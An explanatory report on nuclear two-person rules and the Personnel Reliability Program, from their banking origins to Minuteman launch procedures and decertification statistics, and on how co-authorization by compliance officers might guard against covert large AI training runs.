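# Two-person rules and personnel reliability programs in nuclear forces, and their possible use for large AI training runs

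## What two-person control and reliability screening are, and the AI proposal that borrows them

Two-person control is any rule that prevents one person from completing a sensitive action alone. For example, two bank employees may each hold the key to one of a vault's two locks, and two officers in a missile launch center must turn their keys together. Reliability screening is the practice of examining people before trusting them with such an action and monitoring them afterwards. Nuclear forces use both. The US military calls two-person control over nuclear weapons and their critical components the two-person concept, and the Defense Department's screening scheme is the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). A proposal for artificial intelligence would apply two-person control in data centers, so that nobody could start the largest computations without a second person's approval.

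The danger in each case is the insider, a person with authorized access who misuses it. Fences and guards do little to stop someone who is allowed inside. Two-person control forces an insider to find a partner, and anyone they approach may report the plan. If someone agrees to help, the control fails through collusion, which is secret cooperation between people whose job is to check each other. Screening is meant to make willing partners rare. It also catches people who mean no harm but would be dangerous near a weapon because they are ill or badly trained.

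### From strongboxes to warheads

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017), a history written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the two-person rule to people who guarded money about a century before the Cold War, when many people think the rule began. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. The company kept keys in London and in the port of Folkestone, where the train journey ended, so that nobody could open a safe on the way. Edward Ager, a career criminal, got around this by recruiting railway staff. One of them, William Tester, gave him a wax impression of the first key. Ager made an impression of the second himself, after a railway employee in Folkestone left it in an unlocked cupboard. Officials discovered the theft at Boulogne, when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty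 pounds too light. Pedersen concludes that the locks worked but the company managed its people and keys badly.

American safe-deposit companies made the practice routine, and they worried about lawsuits at least as much as about thieves. If a customer claimed that bonds were missing from a box, the company wanted to show that no employee could have opened it alone. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that companies keep no key to a box once a customer had rented it, and that two people be present whenever the vault was opened or closed. The committee also complained that attendants, out of courtesy or laziness, handled both keys out of the customer's sight, which let one person open the box alone. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could tell the Illinois Supreme Court that the customer and the company had to act together to open a box.

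Pedersen found no document that shows how the practice passed from banks to the armed forces between 1914 and 1962, and suggests only as a theory that other industries copied banks. The earliest nuclear document in the history is a memorandum President Kennedy issued on June 6, 1962, about permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. A Brookings Institution study dates the idea to as early as 1958, with two combination locks on each weapon. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, said the locks should protect a weapon from "an individual psychotic", meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and leave the weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

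Later nuclear procedures followed a logic similar to the bankers'. A 1973 Sandia report describes crews resetting the codes, with one man entering the first half and another man the second. Air Force instructions since at least 1993 have required no-lone zones, areas where no one may be alone because they could tamper with a weapon or critical component.

### Three questions about any two-person rule

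Pedersen reduces the design of such a rule to three questions: what the threat is, how to build the control around it, and how to keep the two people honest.

The threat to an asset depends on who wants it and what they can use to get it. A control that stops a petty thief with burglary tools may barely delay a state with time, money and national resources.

The control can be engineered or human. An engineered control is hardware or software that makes the rule hard to bypass, such as a safe that will not open without both combinations. A human control is a procedure, which works only as long as people follow it. Most arrangements combine the two, as the railway's did, and the procedure is often the weaker part.

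Screening is meant to keep the two people honest, and it ranges from a look at someone's employment history to a full investigation of their finances, health, criminal record and friends. It has no natural stopping point, since the people who do the screening must be screened too. It is also unclear how much the usual warning signs predict. In 2010 the government relations director of TransUnion, a company that sells credit reports, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing any statistical correlation between a person's credit report and their likelihood of committing fraud. Even honest people can be forced to cooperate. In the Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport in 1983, an employee told the robbers which two guards held the vault keys and the separate parts of the combination. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards, who gave in.

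Pedersen reviewed eight industries that use two-person control, including casinos and biological laboratories, and found no sign that any of them had formally assessed whether the rule suited the threats they faced. Anyone who wants to use the rule in another industry should make that assessment, which requires some idea of what needs guarding.

### Large training runs and covert runs

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training adjust the same weights further, for example through fine-tuning on selected examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards good results.

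The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A large run is one that exceeds a threshold set by law or agreement, which in American state law is 10^26 operations. A data-center AI chip of the early 2020s was rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 chips working together would need 58 days. Real runs take longer or use more chips, because chips run well below their rated speed in practice.

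Only an organization with access to a great many specialized chips can do this. The chips sit in data centers that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. Starting a run takes a management decision and a technical step, often by different people on different days. The developer's managers decide to spend the money and machine time, and its engineers then submit the training program to the software that allocates the chips.

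A covert run is a large training run hidden from those entitled to know about it, such as a regulator or the other parties to a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect unrestricted large runs to take place in a few big data centers. If an agreement banned such runs, they expect a violator to split the work across many smaller sites, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 chips would need about 230 days to reach 10^26 operations. Ten such sites would need 23 days if splitting the work between them caused no slowdown. A violator could also train at a data center that inspectors already know about and disguise the training as other work.

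Scher and Thiergart discuss mostly technical remedies. Inspectors could track chips from the factory onward, which Scher and Thiergart consider more promising than searching for secret data centers because few companies make the chips. A data center could also keep a record of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods still needed years of research and development, although physical inspection could often replace them. This delay makes a rule about people more appealing, because an approval step needs no new kind of chip and companies already know how to require a second signature.

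### The thresholds in law

Three American states have written a threshold of 10^26 computing operations into law. California was first, with SB 53, which was enacted on September 29, 2025 and, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), has been in effect since January 1, 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can exceed the threshold even if no single run does. The law covers anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

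New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version covered only models whose computing had also cost more than $100 million, but the final one adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the Illinois law's requirement of a yearly independent audit, which California's and New York's laws lack. The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

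Other jurisdictions set different thresholds or have not yet set one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American bills often set a high threshold by international standards. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, dated September 1, 2026, reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by then. A draft bill from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

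California's figure may change too. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26, but those estimates are now more than a year old.

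Crossing the threshold brings disclosure duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Its report on a new model is due at release, which may be long after training began, and no training run has to wait for anyone's consent. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, goes a little further. Under that version, a large developer could not develop a frontier model in the state from January 1, 2027 without having a current disclosure statement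 on file and paying a fee, but it would not need a second person's approval.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, a large training run would require co-authorization, meaning that it could not start until a second, separately appointed person approved it. That person would be a compliance officer, placed at the developer to make sure it follows a law or agreement. The developer's staff would prepare the run as they do now, and the officer would check that it was lawful and declared before approving it. An honest officer would refuse to approve a covert run and would presumably report it, so anyone planning one would need the officer as an accomplice.

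The nuclear experience may help to show whether that follows and how hard the accomplice would be to find. The answer depends on who the wrongdoer is. Wiesner's 1962 list had separate entries for a deranged individual, disobedient forces and a foreign power, and covert training calls for a similar separation. A lone employee might use the developer's chips for a run that the company does not know about. A company's leadership might order a run and hide it from the regulator, using staff who follow its instructions and machines it controls. A state might breach an agreement with other states by carrying out a run itself or having a company do it.

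## The nuclear two-person rule as written

Many accounts of the American two-person rule cite an eight-page U.S. Air Force instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), usually called AFI 91-104. Surety is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Air Force cancelled the instruction in March 2020 and moved its contents into a longer document, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in April 2022.

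Most of the rule stayed the same after the move, but its stated purpose changed. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, meaning a part that someone could tamper with to help cause an unauthorized arming or launch. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The newer wording is weaker, and it is consistent with the glossary to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), where to "prevent" an event means to make it as unlikely as possible, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen.

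Texts like these are good evidence of how the Air Force and the Pentagon designed the rule, but only inspections and investigations can establish how often crews obey it.

### Who counts as a second person

A two-person team consists of at least two people. Their commander must authorize them, and their supervisor must verify that each one meets five requirements. Each must:

- hold a certification under the Defense Department's personnel reliability rules, which include the PRP;
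- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have a designation to perform the task.

The rule requires two reliable people who can each follow what the other is doing. A guard with a spotless record could not partner with a technician replacing part of a missile's guidance system unless the guard had learned enough to recognize a wrong step. The U.S. Air Force repeats this requirement in its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which govern the Minuteman III, the country's land-based nuclear missile. The Defense Secretary directs the Air Force to apply those rules, and the Air Force may not relax them on its own.

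Technicians must perform nuclear surety procedures exactly as written, so a partner can spot a wrong step by comparing it with the checklist and treat any departure as a reason to intervene. A compliance officer approving a large AI training run would have no comparable checklist unless someone wrote one, and would also need enough technical knowledge to notice that a job submitted as routine was something else.

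The U.S. Air Force requires members of a two-person team to take immediate steps to stop a wrong act and to report any deviation to a supervisor. They must keep enforcing the rule until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon or component. Someone who does not qualify for the team may enter a no-lone zone only for a specific task and with a full two-person team as escort. The escorts must be able to recognize a wrong act by the visitor. The person who controls entry to the zone cannot also serve as the partner of someone inside it.

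For some work, the Air Force also requires an inspection by people who did not do it. Before a simulated launch test on a real missile, a two-person team must inspect the launch site, and neither member can have been on the crew that prepared it. The inspectors physically confirm, among other things, that the crew disconnected the first-stage ignition cable and removed the guidance battery. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, the inspection must start again.

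### Violations and exceptions

Units mark the boundary of a no-lone zone at the entry points inside a facility. They are not allowed to post signs outside, presumably because a sign would show an attacker where to go.

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, weapon system or critical component, even if they touched nothing. Anyone who detects such an opportunity must report it, so witnesses don't have to judge a colleague's intentions before speaking up.

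The exceptions follow from the same definition. In a team of three or more, one person may use a lavatory inside the zone alone, provided that nobody could reach a weapon or component from there and the others know where that person is and why. One team member may also be briefly out of sight where constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. A momentary breach of the zone is not a violation if it gave nobody a chance to do anything wrong.

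After a violation, the Air Force assumes that something unauthorized may have happened and investigates. Its supplement for units in Europe requires them to report the violation through the command post to the wing commander, who must have it investigated promptly. A two-person team then tries to establish whether anyone did anything unauthorized, inspects the critical components involved and verifies their condition. Across the Air Force, a critical component that someone has stored improperly loses its certification unless investigators can positively rule out tampering, which takes more than finding no sign of it.

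People cannot watch every component all the time, so the Air Force also uses locks, alarms and seals. A certified component may stay in a reinforced concrete vault without a team beside it if every entrance has two locks that no one person can open, or one lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors must report to a remote post with staff on duty at all times. Seals on consoles and other equipment show whether anybody has opened it. In the Air Force's European units, people with access to the store of seals may not install or remove them.

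The rule sometimes permits one person to stand guard alone. During maintenance at a launch center, after the team has removed all critical components, one qualified person may watch the door of the service lift room, which leads down to the center. Two approved combination locks must secure the entrance, and nobody may know both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance team must add a numbered wire seal and confirm its serial number with somebody off site when attaching it and again when breaking it. The team receives its seals daily and may not store spares on site, where the person at the door could use one to replace a broken seal.

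Anyone may depart from the two-person concept in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon or component. For example, a lone technician could enter a no-lone zone to put out a fire. The unit must report the event afterwards, and practice for war does not count as an emergency. Under the U.S. Air Force's missile rules, no emergency allows anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or to give an American weapon to foreign forces before a valid order permits the transfer. The rules also apply in wartime.

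### From the order to the launch

Two officers staff each Minuteman launch center, about 60 feet underground, in 24-hour shifts. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the force has 400 missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Each launch center is primarily responsible for ten missiles but can also monitor the other forty in its squadron.

One officer may sleep while the other stays on duty. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act when the risk is higher: when the container holding the crew's authentication material is unlocked, launch codes are exposed, the seals on a console are in doubt, the blast door is unsecured, or most kinds of visitor are present. At other times, the Air Force relies on locks, seals and other launch centers to compensate for one officer being asleep.

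A launch would begin with a coded message. The crew checks whether it is genuine by comparing a code in the message with one in a sealed authenticator, a packet kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. Both must authenticate the order before they send any command to enable or launch a missile. The Stars and Stripes report describes a long checklist in which the crew confirms each action aloud, so that each officer can follow what the other is doing.

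Next the crew enables the missiles, which requires codes. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese, a public affairs airman at a Wyoming missile base, an Air Force code controller compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch the missiles, the two officers must turn one key and three cooperative switches at the same moment. This gives each hand one control, and each officer used both hands at the California demonstration.

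Older launch centers used distance for the same purpose. In the Minuteman II system, the officers took two keys from a small red safe and turned them in consoles 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The whole sequence took less than five minutes. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the same steps at Delta One, a launch center now part of a historic site. In *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, Cannon (2018), a retired chief master sergeant, recalls a slightly different arrangement in centers of about 1968. The commander's launch switch needed a special key, kept in a container that opened only with both officers' combinations. The deputy had a separate cooperative switch. After use, the launch switch sprang back to a position that showed somebody had turned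 it.

Turning the key sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote, and a prompt launch needs a second vote from another crew. The code controller told Wiese that one crew cannot launch by itself. In the older system, the second vote could come from another launch center or from an airborne command post. A plot that relied on two launch centers would therefore need four officers in two places, as well as the codes.

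Protection against two missile officers who conspire seems to depend partly on their lacking a second vote and partly on other crews paying attention. The U.S. Air Force requires a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote, so that other launch centers have time to notice the command and cancel it. This delay makes sense only if a single vote could eventually take effect if no one cancels it.

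For that reason the Air Force normally requires that at least two launch centers be able to monitor each missile and inhibit it (cancel a launch command sent to it). A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin to inhibit the missile immediately. If one center could send a launch command and no other could monitor and inhibit the missile, technicians must go to the silo and lock the missile's safety switch or install safing pins.

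When only one launch center in a squadron still works, the Air Force normally removes its ability to launch but not its ability to inhibit a launch. The crew's control panel then holds only the code that cancels a launch, and both officers have to stay awake. In a serious crisis, higher headquarters may restore the launch codes, but two complete crews of two officers each must then be on duty in the center, and both crews must authenticate an order before anyone acts on it. The second crew substitutes for the missing second center, so four people are still required, but the two crews are no longer physically separated.

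The same system is meant to stop a crew from blocking a launch that the president has ordered. According to Wiese, several launch centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if the crews underground are compromised. The Air Force calls this ability to launch on the president's order despite obstacles "positive control." The need for an extra vote from outside makes a rogue launch harder, but a refusal is less effective because votes can come from many places.

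### Coded locks

Hardware can stop even two colluding officers if it requires a code that neither of them has. The permissive action links in Kennedy's 1962 memorandum are locks of this kind. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), they are inside the warhead and block its pre-arming circuits, which the weapon needs to begin the sequence leading to a nuclear detonation. They are meant to make authorized use easy and to delay deliberate unauthorized acts, but the manual does not claim that they make such acts impossible.

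Some weapon systems have their coded lock outside the warhead. Strategic bombers have a code enable system for the bombs and cruise missiles on board, and intercontinental missiles have a positive enable system, which requires specific codes before launch. Warheads may also have a command disablement feature, which lets someone deliberately ruin critical parts of the warhead, and an active protection system, which may detect tampering and disable the warhead without a command.

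A coded lock works only if its code stays secret, so the U.S. Air Force's missile rules also restrict access to codes. No individual may have access at one time to a combination of codes or coding devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The same ban applies to the teams that carry codes and the teams that install them, so the members of a team cannot assemble the full set together. A two-person team must control any device that contains readable launch codes until the codes are overwritten, replaced or destroyed.

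The Air Force applies the same idea to its own checks. A computer at the missile base calculates a number for each launch site, and crews later use that number to confirm that the memory of the missile's guidance computer is correct. Anyone who has had access to the number may not enter the site until the guidance computer has produced its own number and someone has verified it. Otherwise that person could alter the memory, knowing which number would make it look correct.

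A technician who wanted to misuse a warhead would need physical access, a willing or inattentive partner, and a code that other people control. These layers protect against different failures, so a corrupt partner or a stolen code would not be enough on its own.

### Who may not serve together

The Air Force restricts who may form a two-person team, even among people it has certified. Interim certification lets someone work before their screening is complete. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, though either may work with a fully certified partner.

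Someone with interim certification also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. The pilot would be alone, so no partner could make up for the unfinished screening. The Air Force has to rely more heavily on what it knows about the pilot and on the aircraft's and weapons' controls.

Knowledge can also disqualify someone from a two-person team. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category of sensitive information about how vulnerable nuclear weapons are to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass their safeguards. Current Department of Defense policy bars people with Sigma 14 access from any two-person team that may provide access to a nuclear weapon, and it requires the military services to keep track of who has Sigma 14 access. The ban is fairly recent. The Air Force's April 2013 instruction did not contain it, while a Department of Defense directive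 from the same month set it to take effect six months later.

The published policy gives no reason for the ban, but the two-person concept suggests one. A partner can stop only acts that he or she recognizes in time. Someone who has studied how to defeat a weapon's safeguards might do it quickly, or by steps that look harmless to a colleague with ordinary training. The Pentagon's ban keeps people who know the weaknesses away from the weapons, so a would-be saboteur with that knowledge needs an accomplice with access, or the reverse.

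The Air Force has a similar rule for its studies of how a person or group could cause an unauthorized launch. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), anyone with access to these studies or to the related work on countermeasures is permanently barred from serving on a two-person team. The Air Force must warn people of this before they see the material. They may decline access without penalty to keep their eligibility, and those who accept may still supervise a team but not act as one of its members.

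The separation between knowledge and access applies even to quite senior officers. A squadron or wing commander may visit a launch center while one crew member sleeps only if the commander is the sole visitor, holds a reliability certification, has had no access to the unauthorized-launch studies and does not know the current unlock codes. Otherwise, both crew members must be awake.

### American weapons in allied hands

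The United States keeps nuclear bombs in some NATO countries for delivery by those countries' own aircraft and crews. An American custodial unit holds the bombs. According to the Department of Defense's safety manual, the custodial unit transfers a weapon to the allied unit only after a valid nuclear control order arrives through both channels, evidently the American and NATO ones. Even then, the American unit retains custody until it receives an order that authorizes release. The two permissions normally arrive together.

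Allied personnel may serve on two-person teams with Americans if their government puts them through an equivalent reliability program. The U.S. Air Force still requires an American custodian to stay in the secure area whenever an allied pilot is the only person with authority to vouch for others. American monitors also inspect the allies' handling of seals every month. These arrangements are much tighter than what visiting members of Congress found at European bases in 1960.

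In a launch center, the two officers serve in the same force and answer to the same commanders. At an allied base, the American custodian and the allied pilot answer to different governments, and the mission can go ahead only if the United States releases the bomb and the ally agrees to send its pilot. If states agreed to limit AI training, requiring approval from a second person chosen by another state would be closer to the allied-base arrangement than to the launch-center one.

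The restraint is uneven, however. An American refusal would prevent the ally from getting the weapon at all. If the ally refused, the United States could still use its bombs, because it also has its own aircraft in Europe that can carry them. The ally would stop only its own part in the strike.

### The president and Major Hering

Everyone discussed so far acts on an order from above. The Department of Defense calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons," and no second official has to agree to the president's order. The department defines deliberate unauthorized use to include a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized, so an attack the president orders falls outside the definition.

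Authentication has the same limit. When two missile officers compare the code in a message with the code in a sealed authenticator, they learn whether the order came through the proper system, but not what prompted it, whether anybody advised against it, or whether it is lawful. Reliability screening does little to encourage them to ask because, as Wiese explains, the PRP is also meant to remove people less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

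Two-person control of this kind protects the president's authority from subordinates but does not protect against the president. An AI company that copied it could stop a lone engineer from starting an unauthorized training run, but it would not stop the chief executive from ordering a covert one if both signers worked for the chief executive.

Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer and Vietnam veteran with a Distinguished Flying Cross, encountered this limit while training for missile duty in the 1970s. He asked how a launch officer could know that an order to fire was lawful, and what checks existed to stop an unlawful one. The Air Force discharged him in 1975. Its published missile rules still require both officers to authenticate an order before acting on it, but include no step for them to consider whether the order is lawful.

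## Reliability screening as written and in the program's own figures

Before a lieutenant can join a Minuteman launch crew, a superior must certify the lieutenant as reliable under the PRP. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual for all the services, sets out the steps. Its latest amendment, in May 2022, only updated references and office names. That version was still current in July 2026, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War.

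The manual implements a shorter policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016). That policy was last amended in October 2019, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*. The 2016 text describes reliability as a combination of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence and unquestioned loyalty to the United States.

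### Critical and controlled positions

The Department of Defense sorts nuclear jobs by what a person could do to a weapon. People in critical positions have both access and technical knowledge. Access is the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical component or launch-control material. Technical knowledge is knowing how to tamper in a way that could go unnoticed during normal operations and cause, for example, an unauthorized arming or detonation. Missile crews, bomber pilots, many maintenance technicians and people who handle launch codes hold critical positions.

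People in controlled positions have access to nuclear weapons without technical knowledge of them, guard the weapons, or control entry to the areas around them. Examples are crane operators, convoy commanders and alarm monitors. Clerks, cooks and properly escorted visitors need no certification because they do not count as having access. Certifying officials must review the list of positions every year, and the services must keep it as short as the mission allows.

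An AI developer could sort its jobs similarly. An engineer who can start a large training run and disguise it as other work would hold the equivalent of a critical position, while a technician who only replaces failed chips might hold a controlled one.

### From investigation to certification

The lieutenant's certifying official begins with the security investigation. A critical position requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation closed within the past five years, while a controlled position requires eligibility for a Secret clearance. Everyone in the program undergoes a new investigation every five years, and anyone who has been away from government service for more than two years needs a new one before starting.

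The certifying official may grant interim certification before the investigation is complete if an earlier investigation is recent enough and the candidate has passed every other step. Entry lists and badges must show the interim status so that guards and supervisors can apply the limits on who may work with whom.

Some people in nuclear command and control also face random counterintelligence polygraph examinations, which record bodily signs of stress during questioning, mainly about matters such as espionage and sabotage. Those subject to them include people who can reach both the coding system and the means of sending a launch order, people who produce codes, and people whose failure could almost single-handedly disable an important part of the system.

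A doctor or other specially trained medical worker then reviews the lieutenant's health records, including mental health and dental records. The lieutenant needs a physical examination only if the records are inadequate, and a mental health consultation only if something suggests one is warranted. The medical authority decides which facts are relevant, but the certifying official decides whether the lieutenant is suitable.

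The certifying official also reads the personnel file and any local information about the lieutenant's conduct, then interviews the lieutenant in person. The interview must be separate from any routine briefing for newcomers. The official uses it to explain the program's standards and the lieutenant's duty to report problems. The lieutenant must also take drug tests and show the potential to become technically proficient.

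The official then judges whether the lieutenant is dependable, alert, adaptable, emotionally stable, loyal and of sound judgment. The lieutenant must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty," which could exclude someone who might not turn the key. A compliance officer at an AI developer would need nearly the opposite quality, a readiness to refuse, so a developer could not copy the military's criteria unchanged.

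If satisfied, the official certifies the lieutenant in writing. A more senior reviewing official must already have screened and certified the certifying official. The reviewing official needs no certification if their only duty in the program is to appoint and certify the certifying official. The military thus settles Pedersen's problem of who screens the screeners by ending the chain one level above the certifying official.

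### Observation on and off duty

After certification, the official must observe the lieutenant's behavior and performance often enough to evaluate them thoroughly, and must draw on reports from supervisors, colleagues and the lieutenant. The evaluation also covers off-duty behavior. Certified people must agree to let certifying officials and medical authorities review certain personal records, such as mental health, police and credit records.

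Military doctors may disclose a service member's health information for reliability screening without the member's permission, but civilians and contractors must authorize the disclosure. A private AI company would presumably need similar consent from a compliance officer.

Certified people must report anything about themselves or their certified colleagues that may affect reliability. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which adds detail to the Pentagon's manual, warns that failing to report may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. Before receiving treatment, airmen must tell medical staff that they are in the program. If a doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair critical decisions, the certifying official must be told immediately. Every certified service member in the Air Force takes a drug test each calendar year.

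If an airman has been away for more than 60 days with nobody able to evaluate them, Air Force medical and personnel staff screen the records for that period, and the certifying official interviews the airman again before they return to nuclear duties.

The Department of Defense allows people who have experienced a sexual assault to report it confidentially. If the experience affects their work, the medical authority can advise the certifying official to suspend them without revealing the reason.

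### Suspension and decertification

Suspension takes someone off nuclear duties without starting decertification. Only the certifying official can order a suspension. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official may extend it in three-month steps to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. A drunk-driving incident or a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder leads at least to suspension.

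Decertification is a more lasting removal. The certifying official has 15 working days to explain the reasons in writing, and the reviewing official must then examine the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record. The person can be reinstated only if the original problem no longer exists and the head of the service or agency approves. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must also have had treatment, complied strictly with aftercare for a year and received a favorable psychological evaluation.

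Officials call it disqualification when they reject someone before certification. Under Department of Defense policy, neither disqualification nor decertification is a punishment or a basis for one. This probably makes people more willing to report a colleague, or themselves, although losing a nuclear job can still hurt a career.

The Department of Defense wants certifying officials to consider the whole person in most decisions. The manual lists nine areas of concern: personal conduct, mental health, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. In each area, some facts count against a person and others reduce the concern. For instance, unexplained wealth counts against someone, but an official may excuse unpaid debts that followed a divorce or a medical emergency.

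Six conditions leave no such choice. A person must lose certification, or not receive it, for any of the following:

- failing or refusing treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder;
- illegally producing or selling drugs, including cannabis;
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- revocation of their security clearance;
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in their reliability.

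Unlike the other grounds for decertification, loss of confidence requires no diagnosis, offense or decision by another office. A commander can act on a reasonable suspicion without proof, although the reviewing official still has to approve a decertification. The rule also gives the commander considerable power over subordinates. If an AI company adopted it and made an executive the certifying official, that executive could remove a compliance officer for refusing to approve a covert run.

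### Separate standards for guards

Each service may write its own reliability standards for the people who guard nuclear weapons, as long as those standards contain the same essential elements. The Department of the Air Force has a separate reliability program for its security forces, set out in its rules on carrying weapons and using force. It describes that program and the PRP as functionally the same but administratively different. Both are part of its Personnel Reliability Assurance Program.

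### How many people lost certification

The physician Herbert Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, assembled the Pentagon's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990. Selected years show the trend:

| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
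| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Across all 16 years, about 4% of certified people lost their certification each year. The chance of losing it during a tour of several years is higher. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, estimated from the figures for 1975 to 1984 that about 5% of people would lose their certification if everyone served one year, and 18% if everyone served four.

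The later study by Abrams also breaks down the removals by reason:

| Reason | Decertified, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
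| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

These rows add up to 66,133, the same total as the yearly counts. The total printed in the article, 66,503, is evidently a mistake. The table has no separate category for people who tried to misuse a weapon or a code, so it cannot show how many would-be saboteurs or spies the program caught, if any.

Abrams attributes the smaller size of the program mainly to cuts in the number of weapons and storage sites and to alarms that replaced guards. The main explanation offered for the lower rate of removals is the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. In a 1980 survey, 27% of service members said they had used drugs in the previous 30 days. By 1988, only 9% reported any use in the previous year. Abrams found no evidence that enforcement had become more lax.

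The decertification rate therefore depends heavily on how many young service members use drugs and how often the military tests them. It would be a poor estimate of how many employees of an AI company might help hide a training run.

The 1990 figure counts people removed over a year, many of whom lost certification for drug use, an offense or a poor attitude, which don't necessarily mean that they were unstable. It therefore cannot support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The real number could have been lower, or much higher if supervisors missed most cases.

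### Where the public figures stop

GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter from Congress's audit agency to the Defense Secretary, reports that the program covered about 66,500 people in 1990, including 1,800 civilians. It puts permanent removals below 4% a year. These figures agree with Abrams's, which also end in 1990. No later yearly series seems to be public.

Every service and agency with a personnel reliability program (PRP) must still send the Pentagon its totals for the previous year by February 15. The form in the Department of Defense manual breaks removals down by reason, region, type of position and type of employee. The manual does not require anyone to publish the results.

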